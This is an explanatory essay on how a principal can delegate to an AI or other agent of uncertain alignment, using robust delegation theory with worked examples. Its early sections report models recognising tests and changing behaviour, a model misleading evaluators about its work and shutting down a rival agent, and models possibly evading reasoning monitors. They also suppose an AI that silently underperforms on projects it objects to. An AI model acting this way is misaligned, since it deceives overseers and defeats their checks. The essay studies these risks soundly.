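Even the one number, α, is hard to estimate, because the natural method is to test the AI, and a misaligned AI may pass. If the principal starts at α = 0.75, a pass raises α to 0.97 when a misaligned AI would pass one time in ten, but only to 0.77 when it would pass nine times in ten.

Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which the AI developer Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognized tests and changed their behavior. Anthropic said this may happen more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence that tests provide about alignment.

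Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" that August, as ITmedia reports in *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. The evaluation group METR questioned the methodology of the company's risk report but agreed that the risk is low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

Even a correct rating would not reveal α, because the expected harm is the probability of misalignment times the damage a misaligned AI could do. This product can be low because either factor is low. The risk could therefore rise as models become more capable, even if their alignment stays the same.

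Herrmann and co-authors suggest that a principal who delegates repeatedly could also learn by trial and error, trying the AI, recording the results and gradually settling on the better choice. They add that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. It also assumes that the AI won't behave well at first and then misbehave when something important comes along.

How much an error in α matters depends on the frontier. For the bank, a small error near the threshold switches it between full reliance and none. The triage doctor can tolerate larger errors. Suppose the doctor believes that α is 0.90 when it is really 0.75, and so trusts reports from 0.24 to 0.76. The weighted payoff is 0.756, compared with 0.767 for the right region, 0.750 for ignoring the AI, and 0.688 for full trust. If the doctor believes that α is 0.75 when it is really 0.60, the payoff is 0.746, slightly less than with no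 AI. So a rough estimate is good enough for a principal who can respond in small steps, although an overestimate can still eliminate the benefit when α is near 1/2.

#### Neither friend nor foe

Using a single α also means treating the AI as aligned in everything or in nothing. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 fits neither case. ITmedia reports that in controlled tests that Anthropic designed to draw out dangerous tendencies, the model sometimes misled evaluators or users about the quality of its work. It also shut down a rival when several agents competed in a shared workspace. In other cases, it refused tasks it judged unethical or tried to negotiate the scope of its permitted work.

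An AI could also hold back without saying so. Kumari writes that Anthropic considers this possible during safety assessments, and the same could happen in ordinary work. For example, an AI might complete 80% of the items in most coding projects but only 50% in projects it objects to, and never mention the difference. It would hardly be a saboteur under the formula, since it still does most of what it could do, but it wouldn't be truthful either.

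If we force this imaginary AI into the formula and take zero completed items as the worst case, it behaves as if α were 5/8 in the projects it objects to and 1 in the rest. An average of the two would mislead a principal about both. General safety metrics can mislead too. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. It also warns that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. This supports Herrmann and co-authors' advice to judge delegation one kind of task at a time.

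Clipping would partly protect against an AI that holds back, but it can't recover the work the AI left undone. When such an AI reports that it has found no flaw, a developer who fully trusts the report may release a flawed system. Under a trust region, the developer would treat the report as moderate evidence at most and would still need to run their own tests.

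## Delegating decisions to an agent with unknown or biased preferences

A hospital or doctor that follows maximin ignores the AI, because an agent that might do anything might always do harm. Maximin may favour delegation when the principal can rule out some of the agent's possible aims. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) derives the rules with the best worst-case outcome for a principal who hands many similar decisions to one agent, and the 2014 journal version reports the same kinds of rule.

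In one of Frankel's examples, a school lets a teacher grade a class. The school knows how ability varies among students in general, but only the teacher knows how able each student is. The teacher may be too harsh or too generous, or may give too many top grades and too many fails. The school can't put probabilities on these biases, so it maximises its expected payoff under the worst teacher it considers possible.

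### A forced ranking

Suppose there are two students, and each one's ability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the other's. The school wants each grade to match the student's ability, and its loss is the squared difference between them. Without the teacher, the school gives both students 1/2, for an average loss of 1/12 per student, or 0.083. If the teacher could grade freely, the worst possible teacher would give everybody 1, for an average loss of 1/3 per student.

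The school can instead fix the grades at 1/3 and 2/3, the average abilities of the weaker and the stronger of two students, and ask the teacher only which student is better. The loss falls to 1/18, or 0.056, a third less than if the school ignored the teacher. With N students, a ranking reduces the loss by a fraction (N − 1)/(N + 1), which is 80% for nine students and 94% for 30.

Harsh and generous teachers give the same ranking, since neither can change the list of grades. Frankel calls this *aligned delegation*, meaning that every possible type of agent acts as if it shared the principal's preferences. Teachers who don't care about ability at all are indifferent between rankings, so Frankel has to assume that they pick the one the school prefers. If such a teacher ranked by tossing a coin, the loss would be 1/9, which is higher than if both students were given 1/2.

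Allowing some flexibility for strong classes could help or hurt the school, depending on the teacher's preferences. Suppose the teacher may replace the list (1/3, 2/3) with (1/2, 5/6). An aligned teacher would do this only when the two students are good enough, and the loss would fall to 0.039. But a teacher who just likes high grades would always choose the higher list, and the loss would be 1/12, the same as with no teacher.

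Frankel's main theorem generalises this example. Suppose the possible teachers include some with extreme preferences. These teachers first push the average grade as far as the rule allows, then the spread, and so on, and consider ability only to break ties. Whatever the rule, some such teacher will give practically the same collection of grades to every class. The school therefore loses nothing in the worst case by fixing that collection itself, and it can usually pick a better one. Bonuses wouldn't help either, because a conscientious teacher would ignore them and an apathetic one would maximise the bonus before considering the students.

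### What the school has to rule out

The teacher's preferences can be anything that satisfies a condition called *increasing differences*. Raising a grade must be worth at least as much to the teacher when the student is abler. In symbols, for any grades a₂ > a₁ and abilities θ₂ > θ₁,

U(a₂ | θ₂) − U(a₁ | θ₂) ≥ U(a₂ | θ₁) − U(a₁ | θ₁).

The condition guarantees only that if the weaker student had the higher grade, swapping the two grades would not make the teacher worse off. It puts no limit on how harsh or generous the teacher is. The school's preferences also satisfy the condition, so the school and the teacher agree on how to rank the students.

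A hostile teacher, who wants the opposite of what the school wants, violates it. This teacher reverses the ranking, and the loss rises to 1/6, twice what it would be with no teacher. The school could limit the damage by moving the grades closer together, to 1/2 − d and 1/2 + d. An honest ranking then lowers the loss by d/3 − d², and a reversed one raises it by d/3 + d². Any positive d leaves the school worse off in the hostile case, so under maximin the school sets d = 0 and ignores the teacher.

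A cleverer rule would not change this, because a hostile teacher could always grade as if they had never met the students. That would leave the school no better off than if it had decided alone, and the teacher's most harmful option is at least as bad. The hospital's quota, which fixed how many patients the AI treated but not which ones, failed to satisfy maximin for the same reason.

By the formulas above, a Hurwicz school that fears a hostile teacher sets d = (1 − 2η)/6. It starts to use the teacher when η falls below 1/2, and spreads the grades gradually as η falls further. This does better than a coin toss between the full ranking and no teacher. At d = 1/12, for example, the best-case gain is 1/48 and the worst-case loss is 5/144, while a coin toss with the same worst-case loss would gain only a little over half as much.

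The model also rules out favouritism, because it assumes that the teacher applies the same standards to every student. A teacher who always ranks a favourite student first would cause an average loss of 1/9, which is again worse than having no teacher, although this teacher may have no wish to harm the school. For a principal who relies on maximin, whether the agent might have favourites or enemies among the cases therefore matters much more than the size of its general bias.

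### Budgets, and decisions made one at a time

A school that knows more about the bias can allow more freedom. Suppose the teacher wants every grade to be higher than the student's ability by the same amount λ, which may be negative and which the school doesn't know. The teacher's loss for a grade a and an ability θ is

(a − θ − λ)² = (a − θ)² − 2λa + terms that don't depend on a.

If the school fixes the sum of the grades, the teacher cannot change the term with λ and so minimises the school's loss. Frankel calls this constraint a *budget*, and schools use something like it when they require a fixed class average.

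If the budget fixes the average grade at 1/2, students with abilities of 0.7 and 0.6 get 0.55 and 0.45, whereas the ranking would give them 0.67 and 0.33. The budget preserves the distance between students, and the average loss for two students falls to 1/24, half the loss without the teacher. But the budget works badly if the school is wrong about the type of bias. A teacher who likes extreme grades would give one student 1 and the other 0, for a loss of 1/6. If the teacher might stretch or compress the scale as well as shift it, the best rule fixes both the average and the variance of the grades.

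It also matters whether the agent sees all the cases before acting. Suppose a teacher must pass one of two students and fail the other, and must decide about the first, who is middling, before seeing the second. The school and the teacher would rank any two students the same way, but the school may think a middling student is nearly as weak as the worst, while the teacher thinks such a student is nearly as good as the best. The school would then fail the first student, and the teacher would pass them.

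Increasing differences are therefore not enough when decisions come one at a time. Frankel also assumes that both sides judge a student of uncertain ability by their expected ability, as they do when their losses are quadratic. The best rule is then a *sequential quota*, in which the teacher gives each student a grade from a fixed list and crosses it off. With two students, the grades are 3/8 and 5/8, and the first student gets 5/8 if their ability is above 1/2. The grades are closer together than in the ranking because the second student gets the remaining grade regardless of ability.

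The table gives the share of the possible improvement over no teacher that each rule achieves.

| | Ranking or quota | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Two students, seen together | 33% | 50% |
| Two students, one at a time | 19% | 25% |
| Three students, seen together | 50% | 67% |
| Three students, one at a time | 31% | 39% |

### What the school gives up if the teacher is aligned

Under aligned delegation, the worst-case and best-case payoffs are the same, so an excellent teacher is worth no more to the school than a biased one. An aligned teacher with complete freedom would match every grade to ability. With N students, the ranking loses 2/(N + 1) of that benefit, which is two thirds for two students and about 6% for 30. The loss therefore shrinks as the number of independent cases grows.

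For two students, the rules compare as follows. The worst teacher here is the worst among those with increasing differences.

| Rule | Average loss, worst teacher | Average loss, aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Ranking | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Ranking with a choice of two lists | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Complete freedom | 0.333 | 0 |

A school using maximin would choose the ranking. A school using the Hurwicz criterion to choose among these four rules would offer the two lists if η were between about 0.14 and 0.37, and complete freedom if η were lower. As long as the school can still rule out a hostile teacher, offering the two lists is also better than randomising between the ranking and complete freedom. A 10% chance of complete freedom would have the same worst case, 0.083, but a best case of only 0.050 with an aligned teacher.

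### A single decision

A ranking needs at least two cases. Frankel notes that with only one, aligned delegation would give the agent no input. The principal can still delegate a single decision if it knows more about the agent's aims.

In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026) consider a principal who again uses maximin but is unsure how the agent ranks the possible actions. In the basic version, the principal knows the agent's ideal action in every situation, but not what the agent would choose if that action were forbidden. They find that the best set of permitted actions has no holes. If the decision is a single number, such as a budget, the set is an interval.

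Suppose the rule permits a small project or a large one, and the agent wants a medium one. The principal can't tell which of the two the agent will choose. Permitting the medium project removes this risk, and the medium project is never worse for the principal than the worse of the other two, provided the principal's payoff falls steadily as the project's size moves away from the principal's ideal.

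When decisions have two dimensions, the best rule can again be all or nothing. In an example from slides for the same work, Alonso, Gan and Hu (2025) let the agent's ideal action be any point in a circle of radius 1. The principal wants to move in the same direction from the centre but only a fraction λ as far. If the principal knows how the agent makes tradeoffs, the best rule confines the agent to a smaller circle, whose radius grows steadily with λ. Otherwise, the best rule gives the agent no discretion when λ is below 1/2 and complete freedom when it is above.

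A short calculation with squared losses explains the jump. Suppose the permitted circle has radius r and the agent's ideal lies outside it, at a distance t from the centre. The most harmful point the agent might choose instead is the farthest point on the part of the edge visible from the agent's ideal, where the loss is λ²t² + (1 − 2λ)r². Enlarging the circle always raises this loss if λ is below 1/2 and lowers it if λ is above 1/2, so a circle of intermediate size is never better than both extremes.

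Uncertainty about the agent can thus lead a cautious principal to grant *more* discretion. Alonso and colleagues also find that if the principal and agent agree on enough dimensions of a decision, the principal should leave every dimension unrestricted. Restricting the agent where they disagree might lead it to distort its choices where they agree.

### A known bias in unknown circumstances

The school knew the distribution of ability but not the teacher's bias. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse case. A company headquarters enters a new market and lets a local manager decide how much to invest. The right amount, θ, lies between 0 and 1, and only the manager knows it. The manager wants to invest θ + b. Headquarters knows b from experience but has no idea which values of θ are likely. Its loss is again the squared difference between the investment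 and θ.

Suppose first that headquarters sets a fixed menu of permitted amounts. If the menu includes an amount that the manager would consider ideal in some circumstances, the manager will choose it in those circumstances, for a loss of b². Complete freedom is no worse. The only alternative worth considering is to invest 1/2 whatever happens, for a loss of at most 1/4. He and colleagues conclude that headquarters should grant complete freedom if b is at most 1/2 and none if it is greater.

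Randomising between menus does better. In their example, b is 1/2. Headquarters fixes the investment at 1/4 with probability 1/3, and lets the manager choose anything from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. The fixed investment does worst when θ = 1, with a loss of 9/16. The range does worst when θ is at most 1/2, with a loss of 1/4. The expected loss from randomising is never more than 3/16, or 0.188, which is below the worst-case loss of either menu alone. Weighting the two worst cases by their probabilities would give 0.354, but they can't both apply, because they occur at different values of θ and θ doesn't depend on the draw.

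The best random rule has three parts:

- A default investment a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)) is always available.
- Amounts between a₀ and 2b − a₀ are never available.
- Sometimes the manager may also choose from a range above this gap, whose lower and upper ends headquarters draws at random.

The largest expected loss is a₀². When b = 1/2, the default is 0.41 and the gap runs from there to 0.59. Without the gap, a manager who faces θ = 0 would invest more than the default, because they would like to invest 0.5. They would take 0.45 if it were available, but 0.59 is as far from 0.5 as the default is, so they stay at the default.

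| Bias b | Largest loss, best fixed menu | Largest loss, best random rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.166 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Randomisation helps most when freedom and control are closest in value to headquarters. It also makes the manager's behavior more useful, because the manager must accept a more variable investment to get a higher average one, and this trade is worth more to a manager in a good market than in a poor one. The variability also hurts headquarters, so under the best rule the average investment stops rising once θ reaches 1 − b.

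Companies rarely set managers' budgets at random, but He and colleagues show that an approval process could have the same effect. Headquarters announces the smallest expansion it would consider, and the manager decides whether to apply. Approval is uncertain, and a manager who gets it can choose within a range.

The form of the rule depends on what the principal doesn't know. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) assumes that the principal knows both the average state and the bias. If the average is greater than the bias, the best rule has no gap. The principal draws an upper limit at random, announces it, and lets the agent choose anything below it.

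Combining many decisions, the school's main tool, no longer helps when the principal knows nothing about the distribution. Suppose the manager has the same bias in ten markets, and conditions could turn out to be identical in all ten. If they do, any joint rule has the same average loss as a single-market rule that picks one of the joint rule's ten decisions at random. So the joint rule can't guarantee a lower average loss than the best single-market rule.

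### When maximin and minimax regret agree

He and colleagues describe their rule as minimising the largest regret, but it also maximises the lowest payoff. A headquarters that knew θ would invest exactly θ and lose nothing, so its best possible payoff is 0 in every state. Regret is then 0 minus the payoff obtained, which is the loss. More generally, the two criteria select the same rule whenever the best payoff obtainable with full knowledge is the same in every state.

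They can disagree sharply when it isn't. Suppose a good market also brings headquarters a profit of θ regardless of how much it invests. The payoff becomes θ − (a − θ)², where a is the investment. The random rule still minimizes maximum regret, because the extra profit appears in both the payoff and the benchmark and leaves regret unchanged. But no rule can guarantee a payoff above 0, since 0 is the most headquarters can get when θ = 0. Investing nothing in any market guarantees 0, because θ − θ² is never negative. Headquarters can therefore satisfy maximin by ignoring the manager, even though it then gets 0 when θ = 1 and could have had 1. Maximin was also sensitive to irrelevant payments in the insurance example, and this sensitivity is one reason Guo and Shmaya use regret for choosing among projects.

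Agreement also depends on what "full knowledge" includes. If the school compares itself with someone who knows every student's ability, the best payoff is 0 whoever the teacher is, and the criteria agree. The criteria may disagree if the comparison is with someone who knows only the teacher's preferences. An aligned teacher with complete freedom would cause no loss. If the school knew that its teacher cared only about the total of the grades, its best rule for two students would be the budget, with a loss of 1/24. Ranking causes a loss of 1/18 with either teacher, so its regret is 1/18 with the aligned teacher and 1/72 with the one who cares only about the total. To reduce its largest regret, the school therefore has to let an aligned teacher do more than rank, although maximin favours the ranking.

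### The price of the guarantee

He and colleagues prove that the same random rule remains optimal if headquarters knows only that the bias is between 0 and b, so the manager may be perfectly aligned. The next table uses their formulas for b = 1/2 to compare the guarantee with the average loss when θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Rule | Largest loss | Average loss, bias of 1/2 | Average loss, no bias |
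|---|---|---|---|
| Always invest 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Complete freedom, from 0 to 1 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Best random rule | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.060 |

The random rule has the best guarantee, but it is not the best in either of the other columns. With a strongly biased manager, always investing 1/2 would lose on average only a little over half as much as the random rule does. With an aligned manager, the random rule gives about 28% of the benefit of complete freedom. Even an aligned manager can't avoid the largest loss, because the least they can invest when θ = 0 is 0.41.

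A headquarters with even a rough idea of the likely values of θ should therefore hesitate to use the rule. If the bias is also in doubt, evidence about the manager is useful because ruling out a large bias lets headquarters recalculate the rule with a smaller b. Lowering its upper limit on the bias from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the largest loss from 0.166 to 0.039, a far greater improvement than randomisation alone provides.

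## Choosing among projects that an agent proposes

In the last example, headquarters knew every amount it could invest, but a principal often learns its options only from the agent. Guo and Shmaya study a company in which a division sees which investment projects are available and proposes one or more to headquarters, which accepts one or none. The division can hide a project, but it can't invent one or misstate its worth to either side. It wants its own favourite accepted, perhaps because its managers like running large projects, and it will hide a better project if that helps, but it isn't hostile to headquarters.

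Headquarters doesn't know which projects exist or how likely any of them is, and it commits to a rule before the division proposes anything. Suppose a project is worth v to headquarters and u to the division, where v can be anything from 0 to 1 and u anything from 1/2 to 1, and rejecting everything gives both sides 0. The division then prefers any project to none, and values its favourite at most twice as much as any other.

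### Why maximin gives no guidance

Every rule, even rejecting everything, has a worst-case payoff of 0, because the only available project may be worth nothing to headquarters. The best case hardly distinguishes the rules either, since any rule that always accepts a project worth 1 has a best-case payoff of 1. All such rules therefore have the same Hurwicz score, 1 − η, whatever the weight η on the worst case.

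Regret does separate them. Here it is the value of the best available project minus what headquarters expects to get.

| Rule | Worst-case payoff | Best-case payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept if v is at least 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Accept if v is at least 2/3, otherwise with probability 1/(2u) | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |

Tossing a coin between the first two rules does not help. Suppose the division's favourite project is worth nothing to headquarters, and its least favourite is worth 1 to headquarters. The division proposes its favourite, and the regret is 1 however the coin lands.

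Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, describe the same failure for a buyer who doesn't know a supplier's costs. Costs may be so high that trade is worth almost nothing, so every payment rule that never pays more than the goods are worth is optimal under maximin. Assuming that there is always something to gain doesn't solve the problem, because the rule then depends on the least favourable case. Suppose headquarters is sure that at least one project exists and that every project is worth at least 0.1. It can guarantee itself 0.1, but only by always accepting a project worth 0.1 when the division proposes nothing else. The division can then propose only a project worth 0.1 even when it has one worth 1, which leaves headquarters with a regret of 0.9.

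Another response is to keep maximin and add a way of breaking ties. Kambhampati (2026) notes in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* that maximin can select a large set of rules, some of which are never better than another rule and sometimes worse. One refinement in that paper corresponds to *leximin*, which compares the worst cases, then the next worst, and so on. Leximin would favour accepting too much here. Suppose the division could have a lone worthless project, a lone project worth 0.4, or the 0.4 project together with one worth 1 that it likes less. Always accepting the 0.4 project yields 0, 0.4 and 0.4 in these three cases, and always rejecting it yields 0, 0 and 1. Leximin selects acceptance because its second-worst outcome is 0.4 rather than 0, although rejection would lose only 0.4 in one case and gain 0.6 in another.

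Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, give a reason for using regret instead. A regulator can do nothing about a market in which consumers value the product at less than it costs to make, so it should aim to protect the surplus in markets that have some. Markets without surplus don't affect the choice under minimax regret, because no regulator could have done better in them.

### The best rule for a single proposal

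Suppose first that the division may propose only one project. Headquarters risks either rejecting a good project when the division has no other, or accepting a mediocre one while the division hides a better one.

To see how far it can limit both, consider a project that the division likes as much as possible (u = 1) and that is worth v to headquarters. Suppose headquarters accepts it with probability a.

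1. If a is above 1/2, the division expects more than 1/2 from proposing it. A division that also has a project with u = 1/2 and v = 1 will hide that one, and the regret is at least 1 − v.
2. If a is 1/2 or less, the division has no reason to hide the better project. But if the first project is the only one available, headquarters loses at least half its value, so the regret is at least v/2.
3. Headquarters can choose which of these regrets to suffer, but it can't avoid both. At v = 2/3 they are equal, at 1/3. No rule of this kind can therefore guarantee a regret below 1/3.

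The rule in the last row of the table reaches this bound. Headquarters always accepts a project worth at least 2/3 to it, which Guo and Shmaya call *top-tier*. It accepts any other project with probability 1/(2u), where u is the division's payoff from the project. This probability falls from 1 to 1/2 as u rises from 1/2 to 1, so the division's expected payoff from proposing a lower-tier project is always 1/2. A top-tier project gives the division at least as much, so it proposes one if it can. Headquarters then gets at least 2/3 out of a possible 1, a loss of at most 1/3. If the division has only lower-tier projects, headquarters loses at most half the value of a project worth less than 2/3, which is less than 1/3.

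As an example, let Flagship be worth 1 to the division and 0.6 to headquarters, Upgrade 0.6 and 0.9, and Expansion 0.9 and 0.7.

| Available projects | Project proposed under the best rule | Regret, best rule | Regret, accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | Flagship | 0.3 | 0 |
| Flagship and Upgrade | Upgrade | 0 | 0.3 |
| All three | Expansion | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Headquarters accepts Flagship only half the time, so on average it loses half of the project's value when the division has no other project. But a division that also has Upgrade will propose Upgrade instead, because a sure 0.6 is better than an even chance of 1. The third row shows the loss that hiding projects can still cause. Expansion and Upgrade are both top-tier, so the division can propose whichever it prefers.

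The division is indifferent among lower-tier projects, and the guarantee assumes that it proposes the one that is best for headquarters. A small change to the rule makes this assumption unnecessary. If headquarters sets the acceptance probability at (0.48 + 0.02v)/u, the division strictly prefers the lower-tier project with the highest v, and the largest regret rises only from 0.333 to 0.338.

More generally, let m be the lowest payoff any project could give the division. The bar for sure acceptance is 1/(2 − m), and the largest regret is (1 − m)/(2 − m). At m = 0, a project that headquarters wants might be worth nothing to the division. The division would then hide that project for any chance of getting something else accepted, so a lottery doesn't help and the largest regret is 1/2. At m = 0.9, the division cares little which project it gets, and the largest regret is only about 0.09. If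 headquarters knows that every possible project is worth more than the bar, it should accept whatever the division proposes.

#### What the rule costs with a friendly division

A friendly division, one that always proposes whatever is best for headquarters, would cause no regret if headquarters accepted everything. Under the best rule, it can cause a regret of up to 1/3 because headquarters still rejects some good projects. Headquarters can reduce this regret by lowering the bar. At a bar of 1/2, with the same lottery below it, the largest regret is 1/4 with a friendly division and 1/2 with a selfish one. Lowering the bar therefore raises the largest regret with a selfish division by twice as much as it reduces the largest regret with a friendly one.

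Without a lottery, headquarters faces a worse tradeoff between the two regrets. To limit the regret to 1/4 with a friendly division, it would have to accept every project worth 1/4 or more, and a selfish division could then cause a regret of 3/4. The lottery does better because it makes hiding projects less attractive without rejecting every lower-tier project.

### What several proposals add

When the division proposes only one project, headquarters must either accept it or accept nothing. If the division may propose several projects, headquarters can use a better one as the fallback, but it still has to give the division a reason to reveal that project.

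The division again has a project with u = 1, which headquarters would accept with probability p if the division proposed it alone. If the division also has a project with u = 1/2 and v = 1, it must expect at least p from proposing both. Headquarters can provide this by choosing the division's favourite with probability 2p − 1 and its own favourite otherwise. The regret is (1 − p)v if only the first project exists, and (2p − 1)(1 − v) if both exist. Setting the two equal gives p = 1/(2 − v) and a regret of v(1 − v)/(2 − v), which is largest at v = 0.59. At that value, p is 0.71 and the regret is 0.17, about half the regret with single proposals.

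Guo and Shmaya prove that headquarters can achieve this in general. It promises the division the highest expected payoff it could have got by proposing any one of its projects alone, then picks the lottery over the proposed projects that is best for headquarters while keeping that promise. The division never loses by adding another project to its list. In the three rows of the example, the regrets become 0.17, 0.09 and 0.09. The second is higher than before because headquarters accepts a lone Flagship 71% of the time, so to keep its promise it must sometimes choose Flagship even when Upgrade is available.

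Two proposals are enough to minimise headquarters' largest regret. The division submits the project that determines its promised payoff and the one headquarters likes most. A third proposal can sometimes give headquarters a better lottery, but it doesn't reduce the largest regret. Without randomisation, allowing several proposals doesn't help, because a rule that always makes the same choice from the same list still has a largest regret of at least 1/2.

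### The principal's own lottery

Headquarters assumes the worst about which projects exist but averages over the outcomes of its own lottery. Guo and Shmaya point out that Savage did the same. If headquarters also assumed the worst about the lottery's outcome, no lottery could help, and it would go back to accepting every project worth at least 1/2. Averaging seems reasonable because the lottery's odds are the only odds headquarters knows.

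With a lottery, the guarantee limits the expected regret rather than the loss on each decision. When headquarters rejects a lone project worth 0.66, it loses 0.66, although its expected regret was only 0.33. With a fixed cutoff of 1/2, it would never lose more than 1/2. A company that decides on hundreds of projects can reasonably prefer the lottery, but this is less clear for a company making one decision that could ruin it.

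Guo and Shmaya define a rule so that the lottery takes place after the proposal. Holding it earlier can do better, for the same reason that randomising helped in the investment problem of He and colleagues. Suppose the division may propose only one project. Before the division proposes, headquarters tosses a fair coin to set the bar at 0.6 or 0.8 and announces the result. It then accepts projects below the bar with probability 1/(2u), as before.

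- If the best available project is worth less than 0.6, headquarters gets at least half its value, so the regret is below 0.3.
- If it is worth between 0.6 and 0.8, headquarters gets at least 0.6 under the low bar and at least half the project's value under the high one. The regret is largest just below 0.8, where it approaches 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.
- If it is worth 0.8 or more, headquarters gets at least 0.7 on average, so the regret is at most 0.3.

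The largest regret is therefore 0.3 instead of 1/3, and drawing the bar uniformly at random between 1/2 and 1 lowers it to 1/4. An announced draw doesn't help when the division can propose all its projects, because a single rule can then reproduce the average result of several rules.

#### Keeping to the rule

All of these rules require headquarters to commit to them. Once a division has proposed a lower-tier project, headquarters would rather accept it than get nothing, and a division that expects headquarters to relent will propose only its favourite. With several proposals, headquarters must also be willing to choose a project over a better one on the same list. If it can commit to rejecting a project but not to choosing the worse of two, its lowest guarantee is the same as with a single proposal, which is 1/3 in the example.

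As in the investment problem, an approval procedure can replace a lottery. Guo and Shmaya take an example from a 1986 survey of twelve large manufacturers. An employee who wants to cut a heater's energy costs can advocate only one approach. Division headquarters decides on projects below $1 million, while larger ones go to a corporate committee. These larger projects need enthusiastic support from several managers, who rarely give it to projects that only save money. The employee proposes the small project. Employees are discouraged from inflating their proposals because large projects might not be approved, and they can learn the odds of approval by watching what happens to other people's proposals. The example fits the theory but doesn't show that the company designed its procedure for this purpose.

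### What a Bayesian would do

For a Bayesian headquarters, maximising the expected payoff is the same as minimising *expected* regret, because the average value of the best available project doesn't depend on which rule headquarters chooses.

Suppose headquarters knows that Flagship is available and thinks that Upgrade is missing with probability π. If it always accepts Flagship, it gets 0.6. If it accepts Flagship 60% of the time, a division with Upgrade is just willing to propose it, and headquarters expects 0.36π + 0.9(1 − π). Always accepting is better when π is above 0.56. At π = 0.9, the Bayesian gets 0.6, while the minimax-regret rule for single proposals gets 0.36. At π = 0.3, they get 0.74 and 0.72. Ignoring good evidence therefore lowers the payoff substantially mainly when the evidence suggests that the division has no better project to hide.

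The Bayesian rule is also harder to find. Guo and Shmaya compare their results with those of Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, who in 2010 found the best Bayesian rule for the case where the division proposes a single project and headquarters cannot use lotteries. The bar in that rule varies with the division's payoff in a way that depends on the distribution of projects, whereas the bar under minimax regret depends only on the value to headquarters. The minimax-regret problem can also still be solved when lotteries and several proposals are allowed.

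Savage gave another argument for minimax regret, and Guo and Shmaya repeat it in their work on regulation. A board's directors may agree on what each outcome is worth but disagree about the probabilities. If the rule's regret is at most 1/3 in every case, each director will expect a regret of at most 1/3, whatever probabilities that director assigns.

### Sensitivity to the largest stakes

Minimax regret has its own blind spot. Hartline (2026), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design*, compares three criteria for a seller who knows only that a buyer values an item at between 1 and some upper limit. The third criterion maximises the lowest *share* of the best possible revenue. With an upper limit of 10, Hartline's formulas give these results:

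| Criterion | Lowest revenue | Lowest share | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Share of the best revenue | 0.30 | 30% | 7.0 |
| Minimax regret | 0 | 0% | 3.7 |

Under maximin, the seller sets the price at 1 so that even the buyer with the lowest value will buy. Under minimax regret, the seller draws a random price between 3.7 and 10 and forgoes sales to buyers with low values, because those sales would bring in little. *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making* (2024) also finds that minimax-regret pricing tends to score badly on the other two criteria, though it beats the alternatives in some cases, such as when the seller knows that the median value is high.

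The project rule does better. With u between 1/2 and 1, it always secures at least half the value of the best available project. No rule that holds its lottery after a single proposal can guarantee a larger share. If such a rule accepted nearly worthless favourites more than half the time, the division could propose one and hide a project worth 1. If the rule accepted them half the time or less, it would secure at most half the value of a nearly worthless favourite that was the only project available.

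The bar still depends on the most that headquarters thinks a project could be worth. If no project can be worth more than 0.5, the bar should be 1/3, which limits regret to 0.17. A headquarters that keeps the bar at 2/3 treats every project as lower-tier and risks a regret of 0.25. Bergemann and colleagues make a similar criticism of minimax regret in procurement, where the rule depends on the lowest cost that the buyer considers possible.

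### Contracts for an agent with unknown costs

Headquarters could reject a proposal but couldn't pay the division to behave differently. In *Regret-Minimizing Contracts*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2024) study a principal who doesn't see which action the agent chooses and pays based only on the outcome. The principal knows how each action affects the outcome but not what it costs the agent. The benchmark for regret is the best contract for the agent's true costs.

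A small error about the agent's costs can eliminate the principal's profit. Suppose effort produces a success worth 1, and the principal believes the effort costs the agent 0.30. Paying 0.30 for success would leave a profit of 0.70. But if the effort costs 0.31, the agent won't make it, and the principal earns nothing.

Bernasconi and colleagues' remedy is to start with a contract that would be best for one possible set of costs, and then add a fraction s of the principal's profit to the agent's pay. Let d be the largest amount by which two possible values of any action's cost can differ, with all rewards and costs between 0 and 1. Misjudged costs can tempt the agent to switch to another action, but the cost errors on the two actions together can make the switch look better by at most 2d. With the profit share, the agent also bears a fraction s of whatever the switch costs the principal.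 It will therefore switch only if the principal loses no more than 2d/s. The share itself costs the principal at most s, so the total loss is at most

2d/s + s.

This is smallest at s = √(2d), where it equals 2√(2d). The profit from the best contract can also vary by up to 2√(2d) between possible sets of costs, so the regret is at most 4√(2d).

In the effort example, d = 0.01 and the share is about 14%. The payment for success rises from 0.30 to 0.40, the agent works in either case, and the regret is at most 0.10. Paying 0.31 instead would have a regret of only 0.01. The profit share is a general remedy for problems with many actions, where the principal can't easily tell which payment to raise.

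The main result is that no kind of contract can do much better in the hardest problems. Bernasconi and colleagues construct problems in which the regret is at least √(2d)/4, even if the principal offers a menu of lotteries over contracts. The best guarantee therefore shrinks only with the square root of the uncertainty d, so cutting d to a quarter halves the bound. The upper bound is still 16 times the lower one, and it is uninformative once d reaches 1/32.

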